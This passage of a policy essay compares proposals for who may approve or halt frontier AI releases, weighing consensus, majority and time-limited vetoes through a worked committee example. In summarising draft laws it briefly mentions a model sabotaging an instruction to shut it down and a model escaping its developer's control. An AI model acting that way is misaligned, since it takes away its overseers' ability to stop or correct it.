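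The arrangement has the bias that Bostrom and colleagues describe for groups in which everyone has a veto, since the most worried official can hold up a release that the others consider safe. But it can also hold up safeguards, as it did when Sacks, the person most worried about regulation, delayed a new one with a phone call. When one official or adviser can stop either a release or a rule, the result depends on who is paying attention at the time.

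The President is supposed to prevent this, because the officials all work for him and he can settle their disputes. When CFIUS members disagree, the committee must send him the dispute and its analysis by a fixed date. In the model reviews, a disagreement reaches him only if someone raises it with him, and he may hear only that person's side. If CAISI had been satisfied with GPT-5.6 in July but Cairncross had still wanted more tests, OpenAI could have lawfully launched the model over his objection. It would then have had to guess whether Cairncross could persuade Lutnick to sign another letter.

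## Proposals for who should approve AI releases

Legislators, researchers and Anthropic have proposed written rules that could replace the separate, informal vetoes of 2026. None of the five proposals compared here uses a consensus rule. Four would let developers release a model unless a single official or judge intervened, and the fifth would eventually require a regulator's approval. A consensus rule would add the most protection for releases of downloadable weights, but other rules offer much of the same protection while giving a single objector less power.

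### Five proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement.

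The commerce secretary can begin with a provisional order restricting a model, even before anyone has finished a technical assessment. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days unless the secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding based on the latest facts. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed private evaluators, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours but cannot block a model themselves.

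According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could then no longer cite that risk to justify another export control order like the one against Anthropic. But they could apparently still use other powers if they cited a smaller danger, so the bill gives them a reason to describe a danger as less than catastrophic.

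The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House on the same day in July, covers models already in use. If the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, determines that a serious incident has occurred, the secretary can order the company to shut the model down or take a milder step. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the restriction continues, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a lack of response ends a restriction.

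Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) set out a range of options. Under one of them, an agency could act only on four listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one. The bill uses roughly the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but the risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft.

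*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that Congress may need to give the President a temporary power to restrict models. It proposes conditions for using that power, but not a full procedure. Any use would have to be publicly disclosed and open to challenge in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These conditions would also apply to restrictions on open models.

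Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the most far-reaching proposal. National regulators would at first receive developers' test results, and could later decide whether to authorise high-risk models. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor whether each country's rules met common standards, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced AI chips. The agency would therefore judge regulators rather than individual models. If certification needed consensus, one government could stop a rival from importing chips by blocking its certification.

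| Proposal | Who decides | Vote | Deadline | If nobody decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Release goes ahead, and any existing order lapses | Hearing at Commerce, then federal courts in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | None | 5 days to answer a company's petition | Model stays in use, but any existing order stands | Same secretary, then the federal appeals court in Washington |
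| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | None | 72 hours for evaluators to report a risk; none reported for the judge | Release goes ahead | None reported |
| Center for American Progress | President | None | "Temporary", with no set length | Release goes ahead | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| Belfield | National regulator | Left to each country | Left to each country | No release, once approval is compulsory | Left to each country |

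Congress has also considered making release conditional on testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Semafor reported that three other senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were working on a bill in September 2026 but had not yet made its text public. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

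*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to start, without waiting for a law, by publishing who can stop a model and who answers for releasing one. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop a model, and legislation would make the arrangement binding. A named person would make each decision, and a power to stop would count as real only if someone had used or tested it. The paper's analogy is a rocket countdown, in which one "no-go" holds the launch. NASA's readiness reviews, held before the countdown, do not work that way. In 2006, Michael Griffin went ahead with a shuttle launch despite two "no-go" votes.

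### Four approvals and one objection

Suppose a law requires developers to submit new models to Ada's committee, whose five officials now each represent a different agency. The committee has 30 days to review a model that a developer plans to offer through its own servers. Ada, Ben, Carla and Dan approve it. Erin objects because her agency's testers got the model to break into a simulated hospital network. She wants three more weeks so the developer can build a filter and her staff can test it. Each week of delay costs the developer and its customers $10 million.

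If the committee needs consensus to stop a release, the developer can launch on day 31. Erin then has nothing to bargain with, though she can still warn the developer, which might add the filter to protect its reputation.

If the committee needs consensus to allow a release, the model stays off the market until Erin withdraws her objection. The developer then has good reason to build the filter, even if it thinks she is wrong, as long as the filter costs less than the delay. The developer would have the same reason to accept an unrelated demand.

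Under majority rule, the committee approves the model by four votes to one. Unless it has to wait for every agency's report, it could do so on day 20, before Erin's testers have finished.

Letting the chair decide produces the same result here, because Ada reads Erin's report and approves the model anyway. But one person then has to justify the decision. If Ada had been the one who objected, she could have blocked the model against the advice of all four colleagues.

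Under escalation, both sides' reasons go to the President on day 30. If he has 15 days to decide, as he does in foreign investment cases, the developer gets an answer by day 45. The law also has to specify whether the model can launch in the meantime. The developer could make the appeal largely pointless by launching at once if that's allowed, but if the model has to wait, Erin's objection costs about $20 million even if she loses.

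Whether the three-week delay Erin wants is worth $30 million depends on how likely she is to be right and how much harm would follow if she is. Suppose that, if she is right, attackers would do $200 million of damage before the developer noticed and blocked them. If the extra work would remove the danger, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that she is right is above 15%. Erin puts it at 10% and her colleagues put it at 2%, so even by her own estimate the release should go ahead. An honest objector who did this calculation would withdraw the objection, though an official who expected blame for an attack but not for a delay would probably maintain it.

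### The same objection to downloadable weights

Now suppose that the developer wants to publish the weights. Nobody could withdraw the copies, so the damage if Erin is right might be $3 billion. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance is above 1%, and even her colleagues' estimate of 2% is high enough. (Three weeks may be too short in this case, because users can remove a filter from a downloaded model, so Erin would need to ask for a more durable fix.)

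The four officials who voted yes are almost certain that Erin is wrong, yet on these figures they should still agree to wait. A committee that votes on "is this model safe?" can therefore make the wrong decision by majority vote even when most of its members judge the evidence correctly. It would do better to vote on whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The disagreement between Erin and her colleagues affects the right decision only at intermediate levels of harm. If the harm would be $600 million, for example, the threshold is 5%, so the others should approve and Erin should object.

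If release were the default, the weights would be public on day 31, and proof on day 40 that Erin was right would come too late to keep them private. If delay were the default, the weights would stay private for as long as she objected. The delay would cost less than $10 million a week if the committee let the developer offer the model through its servers in the meantime.

A majority or a deciding chair could still choose to wait, but a mistaken approval would be permanent. Escalating the decision to the President would protect the public only if publication had to wait for an answer.

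Erin would have no vote under any of the American proposals in the table, though the FRONTIER Act would let her try to persuade the commerce secretary. Property damage from the version of the model on the developer's servers would fall well below the $1 billion threshold, but damage from the downloadable version could exceed it. An order served before publication could keep the weights private. An order served after publication would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer, but it would have little effect on strangers who already had copies.

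The AI Kill Switch Act would not help her in either case, because it excludes incidents in structured tests. It also defines covered companies as those that offer models through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. A company that only published model weights would probably fall outside that definition, although the secretary could update it.

### Arguments for a consensus rule

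The example with downloadable weights supports the most common argument for consensus, which is that an irreversible decision needs more agreement than a reversible one. Critics can reply that developers abroad may publish similar weights anyway, and that a default of "no release" already provides much of the protection. Under a majority rule with that default, three officials must still approve a release before the developer may publish. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to require approval in advance, but a weaker reason to require that it be unanimous.

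Consensus also protects expertise that other members lack, as it does at CFIUS, because Erin's colleagues can't ignore what her agency knows about hospital networks. The committee could instead let them outvote her, but only after they answer her objection in writing. This has fewer drawbacks than a veto, but a majority that already has the votes could dismiss her objection in two sentences. An agency that knows things the others don't probably needs a power somewhat stronger than a right to comment.

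The third argument is that several vetoes make it harder for one official to play favourites. The Center for American Progress warns that a President could restrict one company's model while letting a competitor in which he has invested release its own, or that an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. If five agencies have to approve a decision, an official who wants to favour someone needs the agreement of four others.

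But a consensus rule prevents only favourable treatment. It makes unfair refusals easier, because any one of the five can block a company she dislikes. Officials who all serve the same President may also be unwilling to resist him, as the CFIUS review of US Steel suggested. Anthropic proposes a more direct protection. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could quickly challenge a decision in court. That would help against both kinds of unfairness, provided the standards were public and the developer could afford to sue.

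### Arguments against a consensus rule

The most obvious drawback of a consensus rule is delay. Supporters can reply that a deadline limits the delay and that giving trusted partners access during the review makes it less harmful. Both replies apply to a committee that has to agree before a release. Delay is much more dangerous if officials have to agree before they can stop a model that is already causing harm, and the usual remedy for deadlock, which is to let the release go ahead, makes the problem worse.

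The argument over Anthropic's draft bill is partly about this kind of delay. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who objected that Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI preferred the FRONTIER Act's emergency power but conceded that people who distrust the executive branch might reasonably want a weaker one.

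Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a court can act quickly in an emergency and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He added that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz answers that officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters could be permanent.

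Mowshowitz's argument is stronger when an emergency stop is short, since a wrongly suspended model can return within weeks. Cimino's concern carries more weight if the stop has no end date, a problem that the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit partly addresses. However, a developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one, so for several weeks it could get a hearing only from the department that had issued the order.

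A veto also lets Erin hold out for concessions, such as a permanent role for her agency in testing. The committee could partly prevent this by copying the CFIUS rules and allowing only written conditions that address the danger she has identified. Officials who decide alone also bargain. When Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, his letter recorded the company's promises to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, which left no clear guidance for other companies. Replacing a committee with one official therefore leaves fewer people who can make demands but does not make the demands public.

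A related complaint is that nobody is responsible for a decision that five people share. If an approved model causes a disaster, each official can blame the other four. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making one named person responsible for each decision and recording beforehand who supplied the evidence and who challenged it. A defender of consensus could answer that five signatures give the public five people to question. This works fairly well for approvals, but it does little about a false block, because a false block rarely causes a visible disaster.

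Holding officials personally responsible can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such officials to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. They therefore propose that investigators judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than whether the decision turned out well.

The harder it is to get approval, the more a developer gains by avoiding review. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer could stop training just below that threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if new methods made smaller models dangerous. Anthropic would start at 10²⁵ operations for itself and its largest competitors, and might later use a threshold based on what a model can do.

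The main reply to the avoidance problem is broad legal coverage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the computing power used for later retraining counts towards the threshold, and an order against a model normally extends to modified versions and to new models trained largely on its outputs. These rules would make it hard to escape an order by renaming a model. They would not stop a company from moving its training abroad, so Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance.

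### Rules that limit the veto

A committee could let each agency veto a release only for reasons within its own field. Suppose each of the five officials has a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model on a subject she knows, and a separate 8% chance of wrongly objecting on a subject she doesn't. About 60% of safe models would pass if officials could veto for any reason, compared with about 90% if they could veto only for reasons within their own fields.

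The limit also blocks some useful objections. If an unsafe model's only flaw is in cybersecurity, and Erin has a 90% chance of spotting it while each colleague has a 20% chance, unlimited vetoes stop the model 96% of the time and limited vetoes 90%. That seems a good trade-off for a model kept on a company's servers, but a more doubtful one for a model whose weights are released.

Agencies would still argue about the boundaries between fields. Most of the dangerous uses of AI concern several agencies, and an official who wants a veto can describe almost any problem as a cyber risk. The committee could reduce these arguments by assigning each test to one agency before anyone has seen the results. The chair would then need the power to assign any flaw that nobody anticipated.

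Another option is to let a committee member's objection delay a release for a fixed time. If the delay is three weeks, a developer that loses $10 million a week would pay at most $30 million to get the member to withdraw the objection. If the member had an open-ended veto and the developer expected it to last 13 weeks, the developer might pay up to $130 million. A fixed delay also gives the member time to find better evidence.

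If a committee member's objection delays a release for a fixed period, the rules would have to prevent her from repeating the same objection when the period ends. The FRONTIER Act does this for provisional orders by letting the secretary issue another one against substantially the same activity only if the facts are materially different. A fixed delay is less suitable when testers cannot finish in time, because the release would then go ahead with the objection unresolved.

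The committee could also treat an agency's silence as consent, as export licence reviews do, at least for models that stay on the developer's servers. But silence can mean that the agency never tested the model, so when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, it would be safer to require each agency to confirm that it has completed its tests. An agency could then delay publication by not testing, so the chair should be able to assign its tests to another laboratory.

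Published dissents would help outsiders see whether officials had ignored a warning. Erin could not publish instructions for breaking into hospitals, but the committee could disclose that her agency had objected over cyber risk and that the others had approved anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish whether anyone had challenged a decision but keep the challenger's name confidential, so that junior staff could object safely. On a committee where each agency has one seat and its own field, people could easily guess the challenger's identity. Some officials might therefore soften their objections, and others might object mainly to protect themselves from blame in case of a disaster.

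The remaining option is to name someone to decide after the deadline. Erin could file her objection by day 30 and hold the model until day 51, after which the commerce secretary would have a week to approve or refuse it, with written reasons. If the secretary did nothing by day 58, the developer could launch the model on its servers but could not publish its weights. Erin would get three extra weeks to make her case, and the developer would know from the start who would end the dispute and when.

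This design still depends on the secretary's judgment, and a secretary under pressure to approve could overrule Erin without taking her evidence seriously. The law could require a second signature, from an official in another department, before weights are released. That would bring back a small consensus rule, with two vetoes instead of five. It would be worth the extra delay only if the second official had separate advisers and could refuse without losing her job.
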